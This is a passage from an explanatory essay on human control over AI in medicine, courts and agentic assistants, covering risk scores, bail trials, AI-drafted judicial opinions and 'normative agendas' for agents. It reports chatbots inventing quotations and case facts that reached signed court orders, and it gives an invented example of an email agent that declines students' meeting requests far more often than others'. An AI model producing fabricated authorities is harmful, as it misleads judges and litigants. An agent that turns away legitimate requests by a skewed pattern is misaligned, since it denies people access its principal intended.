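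This was a small exploratory study, and people can feel in control without being in control. But it suggests that delay can weaken the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. This problem is likely to be common in medicine. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not learn for two years, or ever, that she missed a cancer.

### What has improved error detection?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Hospitals can change at least the interface and the accountability. The best direct evidence that such changes work comes from a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

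The researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

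The traffic light shows a doctor which recommendation to doubt, which general warnings about AI cannot do. It therefore improves epistemic access where the trained physicians in the 2025 study seemed to lack it. The confidence interval is wide, so the benefit could be large or slight. The physicians received both cues together, so it is also unclear how much each contributed. And the doctor now relies on three more models to warn her about the first. If all four make the same mistake, the light will be green, and she may be less likely to catch the error than with no light.

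The evidence for other remedies is thinner. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they also have training or a workflow designed for collaboration. But a higher average score does not show that doctors catch more errors, since they may be accepting more good advice. Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's keeps their first judgement independent, but it did not stop the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study from giving up right answers when CORA's citations looked convincing.

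Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that clinicians regularly work or do simulations with the AI switched off to protect their unaided skill, but they offer no measurements of whether this helps. They also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately, which would at least show whether their doctors are getting worse at working alone.

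## What does meaningful control require of a judge who uses AI?

A hospital can check many of its doctors' decisions by finding out what happened to the patients. Courts have much less evidence of this kind. If a man commits another robbery after his release, we learn that he was dangerous, but nothing that happens later can show whether he deserved four years in prison for the first one. To know whether a sentence was right, we mostly have to look at how the judge reached it.

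Judges face demands that doctors don't face to the same degree. A judge has to sentence the defendant for what he did, however much she knows about people like him. She has to give reasons, because a higher court can't properly review a sentence without knowing what it rests on. Unlike a doctor making a diagnosis, she also acts in the name of a political community.

### The argument for public control

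*Justice by Algorithm* (2023) bases its argument about AI on the judge's role as a representative of the community. It compares two imaginary judges, Judy and Joe. Judy weighs each case herself, while Joe always follows a program called ProTRACTOR instead of using his own judgement. The program is as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence. Few if any real judges behave like Joe, and no existing software is known to match ProTRACTOR. The paper sets aside bias and inaccuracy to examine whether anything else is lost when a judge defers to a machine.

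What goes missing, according to the paper, is condemnation. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Sentencing should condemn people for their crimes.
2. A sentence condemns in the right way only if someone with the standing to speak for the political community is morally responsible for it.
3. A judge who simply follows an algorithm is not morally responsible for the individual sentences.
4. Courts may therefore use algorithms in sentencing only if public agents keep meaningful control over the decisions.

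The paper calls this condition "meaningful public control". The public agent can be a judge or an official at the agency that designs the software.

The first premise draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that punishment differs from a penalty, such as a parking fine, because it expresses disapproval. This disapproval benefits victims by showing them that their community takes their rights seriously. Critics reply that prison is a drastic way to express disapproval when a public statement might do. But this objection applies to punishing people *in order to* condemn them. If some other aim justifies prison, such as preventing crime, the judge can condemn the crime at sentencing without making the punishment harsher.

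Another philosopher, Tommie Shelby, argues that the state condemns a crime through the conviction, not the sentence. A guilty verdict does express condemnation, but it does not show how bad the crime was, and the sentence can. Shelby also argues that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes may have no standing to condemn them. *Justice by Algorithm* accepts that handing sentencing to private software may then lose much less, but still prefers public officials because they make the state's hypocrisy easier to see. This may be true, but the argument now depends on the value of openness rather than the value of condemnation.

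The premise about Joe is more doubtful. He could ignore the program whenever he liked, and we would blame him if he knowingly followed a bad one. The paper replies that the relevant kind of responsibility is attributability, not blame. A sentence is attributable to Joe if he is its author and it reflects his values. If ProTRACTOR had a hidden racial bias, its sentences would not reflect Joe's values, just as the biased hiring system's rejection of April did not reflect Herbert's. We could ask Joe to justify relying on the program, but it would make little sense to ask him why this burglar got three years.

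Fischer and Ravizza's theory raises some difficulty for this reply. By their standard, someone who settles a matter by tossing a coin can still be answerable for the result, and Joe has chosen a far better method. But a person can be answerable for a result without expressing anything by it. If Joe gives one robber eight years and another four, he may be answerable for both sentences and still have no opinion about which robbery was worse. That is enough for the argument if condemnation requires an opinion.

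Because of the second premise, the paper requires more than meaningful *human* control. An engineer at a private company who designed the software to treat certain crimes harshly might satisfy the tracing condition. But the engineer would condemn criminals as a private individual, and a victim needs to hear that condemnation from the community.

The paper argues that a company does not speak for the community just because its software applies values that most people share. Someone who disagrees could cite the philosopher David Miller, who has argued that members of a like-minded group can be responsible for what some of them do with the others' support. The paper answers that this kind of responsibility concerns who should bear the burdens of an outcome. Taxpayers might owe compensation for a wrongful sentence without having made the decision themselves. A company also has financial interests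 that may lead it to depart from the values it is supposed to apply. The paper would still allow a government to hire private developers if the government specifies the algorithm tightly enough to control what it does.

Meaningful control would not require that the judge be the one in control. Judges might be unable to understand a sophisticated program, or might trust it too much even if they could. Control by public designers looks more achievable, though machine learning makes it harder because nobody writes the rules that such a program uses.

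Moving control to the designers has a drawback that is easy to miss in the argument from condemnation. Officials who write a sentencing rule can condemn a kind of crime, as legislators already do when they set the maximum penalty for robbery, but not what a particular defendant did, because they have never heard of him. If his case has a feature that the rule ignores, only somebody in the courtroom can notice it. So even if public control is necessary, which is all the paper claims for it, a judge who owes the defendant an individual decision also needs some control of her own.

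Insisting on human judgement can also do harm if the machine is better. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* makes this case with a study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained an algorithm on data about 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and tested it on more than 100,000 other cases. In simulations, it reduced missed court dates and re-arrests by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These are estimates, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but even the lower ones (14.4% and 18.5%) are large.

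Bail differs from sentencing because the court has not yet found the defendant guilty. It has nothing to condemn, and its task is mainly to make a prediction. The argument from condemnation is therefore no reason to keep a better predictor out of bail hearings. An algorithm could even improve public control of bail, because elected officials could see how many people they would have to jail to prevent a given amount of crime, and choose openly. The court would still owe any defendant it jails reasons and a way to challenge them.

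### A risk score at sentencing

Real sentencing software is far more limited than ProTRACTOR. The leading American case concerns COMPAS, a program that scores people's risk of reoffending on a scale from one to ten. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS scores, all three of which were high. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

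Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, but the state's supreme court disagreed. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that judges may consider COMPAS within certain limits. The opinion is detailed enough to show how much control the people in the courtroom kept when the score was used.

**Does it respond to mitigating facts?** COMPAS misses many of them because it relies largely on criminal history and makes limited use of things that can change, such as drug use. Suppose two men with identical records and circumstances commit a robbery, one as its ringleader and the other because somebody threatened his family. They could get the same score, although the second man deserves a lighter sentence. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases because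 of circumstances the score misses. The department also warned that people who are young and unemployed, were first arrested early and have failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

COMPAS was not meant to measure what anyone deserves. As Bradley pointed out, a sentence has purposes besides preventing reoffending, including retribution and deterrence, and a prediction about future crime is irrelevant to how blameworthy a past crime was. Courts can still meet the tracking condition if the judge responds to what the score leaves out, but meeting it then depends on her, since the software contributes nothing to that part of the decision.

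**Does anyone in court understand it?** In Loomis's case no one did, including the judges who had to answer for the sentence. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated the way the software weighs each factor as a trade secret. A defence expert testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that her own court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief explaining the software, but the court refused it over her dissent.

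The judge can check the inputs to the score. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and their answers, including that he had 12 previous arrests, and he could have challenged any wrong answers. The court thought this gave him enough opportunity to contest the score. But neither he nor the judge could work out how much the score would have changed if the true number of arrests had been six.

They also had no good way to tell how much the score added to what they already knew. The trial judge later explained that he had first looked at Loomis's history and offences, and that COMPAS had then "reinforced" his assessment. COMPAS relies mostly on criminal history, so much of this agreement came from counting the same history twice. The score might still have been useful evidence of how strongly such a history predicts reoffending, but the judge could not treat it as independent confirmation of his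 assessment.

A Wisconsin judge is formally free to disregard the score, but she has practical reasons to follow a high one. If she releases someone with a high score who then commits a violent crime, journalists can find the score on file, whereas nobody will ever know if she imprisons someone who would not have offended again. Many American judges also have to win elections. Doctors face similar pressure to follow a high Narx Score when they prescribe, though they risk losing their licence and judges do not.

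### What the court's safeguards achieve

Bradley set limits on how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can safely live in the community under supervision. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that includes COMPAS scores has to carry a written warning that:

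- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- COMPAS was developed for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

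The warning improves the judge's epistemic access a little, because she learns from it what she doesn't know. But she can't use it to tell whether the score is wrong about the defendant in front of her. After reading that some studies suggest racial bias, she still can't work out whether to take two points off this defendant's score or none.

The duty to give independent reasons is more valuable, because an appeal court can examine them. But a score can influence a sentence even when the judge gives independent reasons for it. The Loomis court relied on the trial judge's later statement that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, but people do not always know what influenced them, and a judge defending his own sentence has an obvious motive to say this.

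Two justices who agreed with the result thought the limits needed to be clearer. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The two differ in principle, but an outsider reading the transcript would struggle to tell which the judge had done. Abrahamson's proposal is easier to enforce. She would require the judge to discuss on the record the tool's relevance to the sentence and its strengths and weaknesses. A judge who could not do so would have to learn more about the tool or not use the score, and either would be an improvement.

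### When AI drafts the ruling

Risk scores come without reasons, but language models produce many, and these can read well even when the cases they cite don't exist.

In June 2025, the chambers of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the company CorMedix. The defendants' lawyers complained that it attributed statements to the defendants that they had never made, quoted passages that didn't appear in the decisions it cited, and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, according to a letter to the judge from Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the judge withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers wrote to him. Neals (2025) told the Senate that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission,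 and that somebody had filed an early draft by mistake before the usual review.

A similar thing happened in Mississippi that July, in a case about a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. The judge, Wingate (2025), wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary order, which also went out without the usual review. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". The errors in the two judges' orders included misquotes of state law and references to people who had nothing to do with the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

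The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges signed the rulings. Neither judge said in his letter whether he had read the draft first. A signature gives a ruling its legal force, so whoever can withhold it has causal power. But a judge who signs without reading the draft knows little more about what he is doing than the person who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on.

Reading a draft is not always enough to give a judge control over it. Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks wrote, and few people think this deprives them of control. The judge can ask why the draft cites a case, and a clerk who has read the case can answer. A clerk who got the case from a chatbot and never looked it up can't. To have control over a draft, a judge needs to know that somebody has confirmed its facts and authorities. She must also decide for herself whether the argument works and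 be prepared to change the result if it doesn't.

The later history of the Mississippi case shows why that willingness matters. On 22 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out a further order by Wingate and reassigned the case to a different judge, as Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. In passages quoted in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the appeals court objected that he had merely cut the invented facts from his first order without explaining why the order should still stand. The court also found serious mistakes of law.

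Wingate said in his letter that the errors did not affect his core legal reasoning. If that is true, the invented facts were never among his reasons, and the order gave the parties a false account of why he ruled that way. If they were among his reasons, he should have reconsidered the result once they were removed. The parties cannot tell from the order which is true, so it failed to explain his ruling properly even if the result was right.

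It is easier to establish who was responsible for these rulings than who controlled them. Neals had already forbidden his staff to use generative AI for research or drafting, so he had evidently foreseen this kind of risk, though he described the episode as "unforeseeable". He had given the instruction only verbally, and his chambers' procedure let an unreviewed draft reach the public record. Grassley argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* that a judge can no more blame an intern than a lawyer can blame a paralegal. He is right that the judge must answer for the ruling, but this does not mean the judge controlled its contents when it was issued.

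The two judges chose different remedies. Neals put his ban in writing, but a ban is hard to define because, as he acknowledges, ordinary legal research tools now contain AI that users can't avoid. Other judges and some law professors think courts would gain more by adopting the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft before it reaches him, and the cited cases to be printed and attached. This should catch invented cases whether or not anyone admits to using AI. The judge must still decide whether real cases support the conclusion.

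Both chambers missed the errors that led to the corrections, and lawyers for the parties found them. A litigant without a lawyer might have accepted a ruling based on cases that did not exist.

### Rules for courts

The administrative office of the American federal courts issued temporary guidance on 31 July 2025, shortly after both rulings. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the guidance allows judges and their staff to use and experiment with AI, and suggests that they consider whether to disclose this. That suggestion gives the parties no right to know whether AI was used in their case.

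The EU's AI Act goes further by classifying AI as high-risk if its purpose is to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Article 14 will therefore cover such systems once the postponed duties start. The Act does not classify purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, as high-risk. Its preamble says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain a human activity. UNESCO's non-binding guidelines for courts and tribunals also treat AI as an aid to judges, not a substitute for them.

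Colombia's Constitutional Court applied this idea in judgment T-323 of 2024, when it reviewed the decision of a judge who had put questions to ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's medical care. The Court found no violation of due process, because the judge had already reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. But it held that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning, and that judges who use AI must be open about it and verify what it produces. It also ordered the body that administers Colombia's judiciary to issue guidelines.

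The Colombian court and the Loomis court both upheld a decision partly because AI had apparently not changed it. That is a safe reason to uphold a decision, but it is poor guidance for judges, who have little reason to consult a tool that must never affect what they decide. A judge might learn from a language model about a precedent that both sides had missed, read it, and change her mind. The AI would have changed the outcome, but her reason would be the precedent, which she could defend on appeal. If a score calculated by a secret method led her to choose prison, she could report the score but couldn't explain what about the defendant justified the harsher sentence.

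## How do judges in practice respond to algorithmic advice?

A judge's written reasons may not show how much a risk score influenced her, which was one of the difficulties in the Loomis case. Researchers therefore compare the decisions judges make with and without a score, and count how often judges depart from the recommendation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research, nearly all of it American, and concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing and that judges often override them. The review found no sign of the over-reliance that experiments have found among clinicians.

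Judges have good reason to override the scores sometimes. According to a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, when one defendant later reoffends or misses court and another does neither, the tools that American courts use before trial give the first defendant the higher score about 64% to 73% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A high rate of overriding does not show that judges have control. Suppose that the files of 20 out of 100 defendants contain information that matters to the decision but is missing from the score, such as evidence that an arrest belongs to someone else. Two judges each override the recommendation 25 times.

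| | Departures in the 20 cases with such a fact | Departures in the other 80 cases |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 18 | 7 |
| Second judge | 5 | 20 |

The first judge departs from the score in 90% of the cases where it leaves out a relevant fact and in about 9% of the rest. The second departs from it in 25% of both kinds of case, so her departures don't depend on whether a fact is missing and do not meet the tracking condition. A third judge who checked every file and always ended up agreeing with the score would have more control than the second.

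### Sentencing in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia lengthened prison terms for violent offenders. To free space for them, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and in July 2002 it introduced a statewide risk score to help choose whom to divert. The score applied to people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the score was low enough, the judge's worksheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges could still impose the usual sentence without explaining why.

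*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion. These departures were all towards harsher sentences. Even so, people who scored just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people who scored just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so the recommendation probably caused the difference.

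Overall, the tool did not reduce incarceration among nonviolent offenders, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to use the score less over time.

Judges often departed from the score because of the defendant's age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores. But courts have traditionally been lenient with young people because they consider them less blameworthy. After Virginia introduced the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, this relative increase was 15 percentage points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures as "suggestive of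 alternative objectives".

This is good evidence that the judges responded to a relevant reason, since the score was designed to predict reconviction, not to measure blame. But the evidence is a pattern across thousands of cases, and a judge who was lenient to everyone under 23 would fit it without considering how mature any of them were. Prosecutors were also partly responsible, because most convictions came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the two sides had agreed on and the judge only approved.

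Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky among the research on whether people interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race or age.

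A second Virginia tool shows how following a score might give a judge more control. It covered sex offenders and could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape fell after its introduction. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a mistaken release harms them more than a needless sentence does. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, as a possible explanation, that a low score protected judges from political attack when they wanted to be lenient. If so, these judges relied on the score to act on their own view of the case.

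### Bail in Dane County

Virginia introduced its tool everywhere at about the same time, so Stevenson and Doleac had to infer its effect from cutoffs and from comparisons with offenders it did not cover. A randomised trial avoids much of this difficulty. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report what they call the first such trial of risk scores and judges' decisions in real criminal cases.

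The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge could require cash bail, a deposit the person must make with the court to go free, or accept a "signature bond", a signed promise to return. Court staff gave the judge the ratings and the recommendation if the case number was even and withheld them if it was odd.

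*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations in 1,891 cases, including cases where the judge never saw the recommendation.

| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge accepted a signature | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature, judge required cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
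| All departures | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| All signature bonds | 74.8% | 74.4% |

When judges departed from the tool, they were usually more lenient. Judges agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases when they did not see its recommendation and about 75% when they did. The second figure alone would overstate the tool's influence, because most of that agreement would have occurred without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but in these counts that is the rate of agreement for cases in which judges did not receive them.

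The proportion of signature bonds barely changed, because some decisions became harsher and others more lenient. The share of defendants arrested for a new crime also barely changed in the preliminary data, at 28.0% when the judge had no recommendation and 27.3% when the judge had one. Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions, but the gap between men and women may have widened. With the recommendation, the share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. The tool does not use gender, so if this result is more than chance, the judge applied the same advice differently to men and women.

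### The outcomes that nobody observes

To find out whether a judge was right to depart from the algorithm's advice, a researcher needs to know what the defendant would have done if released on a signature. Nobody can observe this if the judge required cash bail. A defendant who stays in jail cannot rob a shop or miss a court date, so researchers cannot tell a needless detention from one that prevented either. Defendants who were released are a poor guide to those who were detained, because the judge may have released them for a good reason that is not in the data. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

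Random assignment gives a partial solution. The people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond fall into two groups: those who receive one, whose good behaviour researchers can see, and those from whom the judge needlessly requires cash bail, whom researchers cannot identify. Apart from chance, the two groups together make up the same share of defendants whether or not the judge sees the recommendation:

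released and no new arrest + needless cash bail = the same total in both arms of the trial

If the first share rises by one percentage point, the second must therefore fall by one. In Imai and colleagues' preliminary data, the first share was 52.4% (494 of 943 cases) without the recommendation and 53.1% (503 of 948) with it, so the second, needless cash bail, must have fallen by about 0.7 points. Releases on a signature that were followed by a new arrest can be counted directly, and they fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. In total, errors fell by about 1.7 points.

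Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more refined form of this calculation. They found no statistically significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. They also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature, and found no clear evidence that the judge was overriding the tool correctly.

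The method can measure the change in the number of errors but not the total, and it cannot identify individual mistaken decisions. It is even weaker at estimating how the tool would have performed alone, because no court let the tool decide cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range of possible results for that comparison, but the range was narrow enough to show that relying on the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed.

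Whether this makes the judge better depends on how people weigh the two kinds of error. For violent crime, the judge does better if a needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a release that leads to a violent offence. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better. The result is also weak evidence that the judge's departures followed relevant facts, because a judge who was more lenient to everybody would also impose less needless bail.

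A trial in one court also provides limited evidence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate additional judges with different biases in how they respond to scores, and examines how this changes the trial's estimated effect. A tool might therefore appear useless or helpful partly because of which judges took part.

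### The same tool in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial of the Public Safety Assessment, covering 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there were much harsher than the tool. In 52.7% of the cases where they did not see its recommendation, they imposed cash bail although the tool favoured release without it. This fell to 46.1% when they saw the recommendation. Judges were more lenient than the tool in only about 5% of cases in each group.

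Utah's judges departed from the tool's advice in more than half of all cases, even when they could see it. Among people the tool recommended for release, judges required cash bail from about 80% without the recommendation and 72% with it. Seeing the advice seems to have made judges somewhat more lenient, but most of the disagreement remained.

Utah's judges do not necessarily have twice as much control as Dane County's, because part of the disagreement may concern policy and not the facts about a defendant. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that local officials, including prosecutors and public defenders, choose which recommendation goes with which combination of scores. A judge can accept that a man has a low risk of reoffending and still think the recommendation the officials chose for his scores is too lenient.

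The arrest figures don't show whether the judges or the tool were right. Among people in the group without recommendations whom the tool would have released, police later arrested 9.8% of those the judge released and 14.0% of those the judge required to post cash bail. The second rate may be higher because the judges noticed signs of danger that the tool missed, or because bail or detention made some people more likely to offend, for example if they lost their jobs. But detention would also lower that rate by preventing some crimes while people were in jail.

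Imai and colleagues in Utah point out that even a perfect prediction of what someone would do if released leaves out half of what the judge needs to know. They distinguish four kinds of defendant:

- people who would not be rearrested under either decision;
- people who would be rearrested only if released without bail;
- people who would be rearrested only if the judge imposed cash bail;
- people who would be rearrested under either decision.

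Some people would be rearrested only if released without cash bail, while others would be rearrested with or without it. An ordinary risk score gives both groups the same high rating, although bail prevents a new arrest only in the first. A judge could have a very good reason to depart from a high score when bail would achieve nothing, but a study that checked only whether the person was rearrested would record her decision as a mistake.

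The Utah trial is unusually well suited to studying control because judges made these first decisions from documents alone, and the researchers obtained everything the judges saw, including the arresting officer's sworn account. They can therefore examine which facts the judges responded to without worrying that a judge noticed something missing from the records. The arrangement is worse for defendants, because neither they nor their lawyers could say anything before the decision.

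### Tests with language models

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, the information about Dane County's defendants that the risk tool used, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its decisions were harsher than the judge's and would have required more needless bail. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 newer model configurations in the role of judge to study what makes them easier or harder to persuade.

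Both tests examined models rather than sitting judges, so they help show whether a model would be a good judge, but not how a judge would respond to a model's advice. Judges readily override risk scores, but they may be less ready to override advice from a language model, since a model's citations helped persuade physicians to abandon correct answers.

### Which departures follow relevant facts?

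Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes when a court assigns cases at random to judges who differ in leniency. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 are rearrested, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 are rearrested. If the lenient judge would also release everyone the strict judge releases, the ten extra releases account for eight extra rearrests, so the strict judge was detaining people who were likely to offend. If the ten had accounted for only one extra rearrest, most of those detentions would have been needless.

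Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail in New York City used differences of this kind. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it found that stricter judges detained extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses. An algorithm trained to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, which suggests that the judges were applying their own standards inconsistently.

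Stevenson and Doleac think such studies may exaggerate how often judges mispredict, because a bail judge may recognise that a teenager is high-risk and still be reluctant to jail him. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, New York's law told judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. By that standard, a judge who released a high-risk 19-year-old because he was young would be making a mistake, even if she had predicted his behaviour perfectly. Whether his youth was a relevant reason depends on whether the legislature alone decides which reasons are relevant.

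The best evidence about how judges depart from algorithmic advice comes from a 2025 study of 62 bail judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. Some of these judges made better decisions than the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers collected more details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless. These details helped to predict the better judges' decisions, but not those of the worse judges. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a poor predictor of whether someone will miss court or reoffend.

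This resembles the difference between the two invented judges who each departed 25 times. Both kinds of real judge used their discretion, but only the better ones seem to have used it in response to facts that mattered. The sample is small, and the researchers had to infer the judges' reasons from patterns in their decisions. Courts could still use the result to tell judges which of the factors they habitually rely on do not predict misconduct.

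Much of sentencing can't be tested this way because it depends on what the defendant deserves. Researchers can discover which facts influence judges, as Stevenson and Doleac did with age and race, but they need a moral argument to show that youth is a good reason to depart from a score and race is not.

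## Can people control an AI agent by setting its terms in advance?

People have far less opportunity to check an AI agent's work than a bail judge has to check a single recommendation about a single defendant before making a decision. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning, dividing the goal into smaller tasks, using other software and taking a great many steps, most of them trivial. The agent that handles the research leader's correspondence, for example, sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines requests that look unimportant and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour.

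She could approve every step. But if the agent handles 40 items an hour for eight hours and she spends a minute on each, she will spend five hours and 20 minutes a day on approvals, and she might as well answer the messages herself. She could instead review the totals at the end of each month, but by then the agent may have done harm that she can't undo.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. Every output must pass through the person in the loop, even if she approves them all without reading, while the person on the loop can redirect the system. Someone who steps in while the system is running can change its current decision, but someone who reads the logs later can change only future decisions.

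Baum and Laux add a third possibility, in which a person sets limits before the system acts. For example, a person can adjust beforehand how readily a car brakes in an emergency, even though nobody can intervene in the braking as it happens. Baum and Laux count this as control over a running system, and not just as part of its design, if the limits are for a particular use and the person can revise them after seeing how the system behaves.

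### The normative agenda

Kevin Baum, Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux develop this third possibility, which they call anticipatory oversight, in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. A person writes a "normative agenda" for the agent, lets it act on those terms, inspects the record and revises the agenda. An agenda usually has four parts, shown here with invented examples.

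| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first | Answer routine messages within a day |
| Limits of authority | What the agent may and may not do | It may decline meetings but not agree to give talks |
| Considerations | Values and duties to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Unpublished work is confidential |
| Triggers for handing back control | When the agent must stop and ask | Somebody makes a complaint |

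Managers have long worked in a similar way, setting goals and limits for their staff beforehand and judging the results afterwards. But a manager can rely on what a human secretary has learned from years of working with other people, and can ask whether the secretary sees why something matters. An agent might answer that question very well without behaving any differently. Baum and colleagues conclude that the research leader has to write down much that she could leave unsaid with a person, especially her distal reasons, such as her values and long-term commitments.

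Many of these reasons come with her roles as a supervisor and as a member of an institution, so she has a starting point. But her roles can conflict, for instance when a student needs urgent help on the day her funder expects a report. Most of her instructions will also have exceptions. The agent may normally turn down unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist is one of her long-standing collaborators. Baum and colleagues think nobody could list every such exception in advance, so they want an agenda that people can keep revising.

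### One week with the secretary agent

In Baum and colleagues' main example, the agent declines meetings for good reasons. The slot is taken, the person is unfamiliar, or the topic is peripheral. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the calendar, so the agent turns students away far more often than anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one week's record looks like this:

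| Who asked | Requests | Declined | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Everyone else | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Total | 60 | 24 | 40% |

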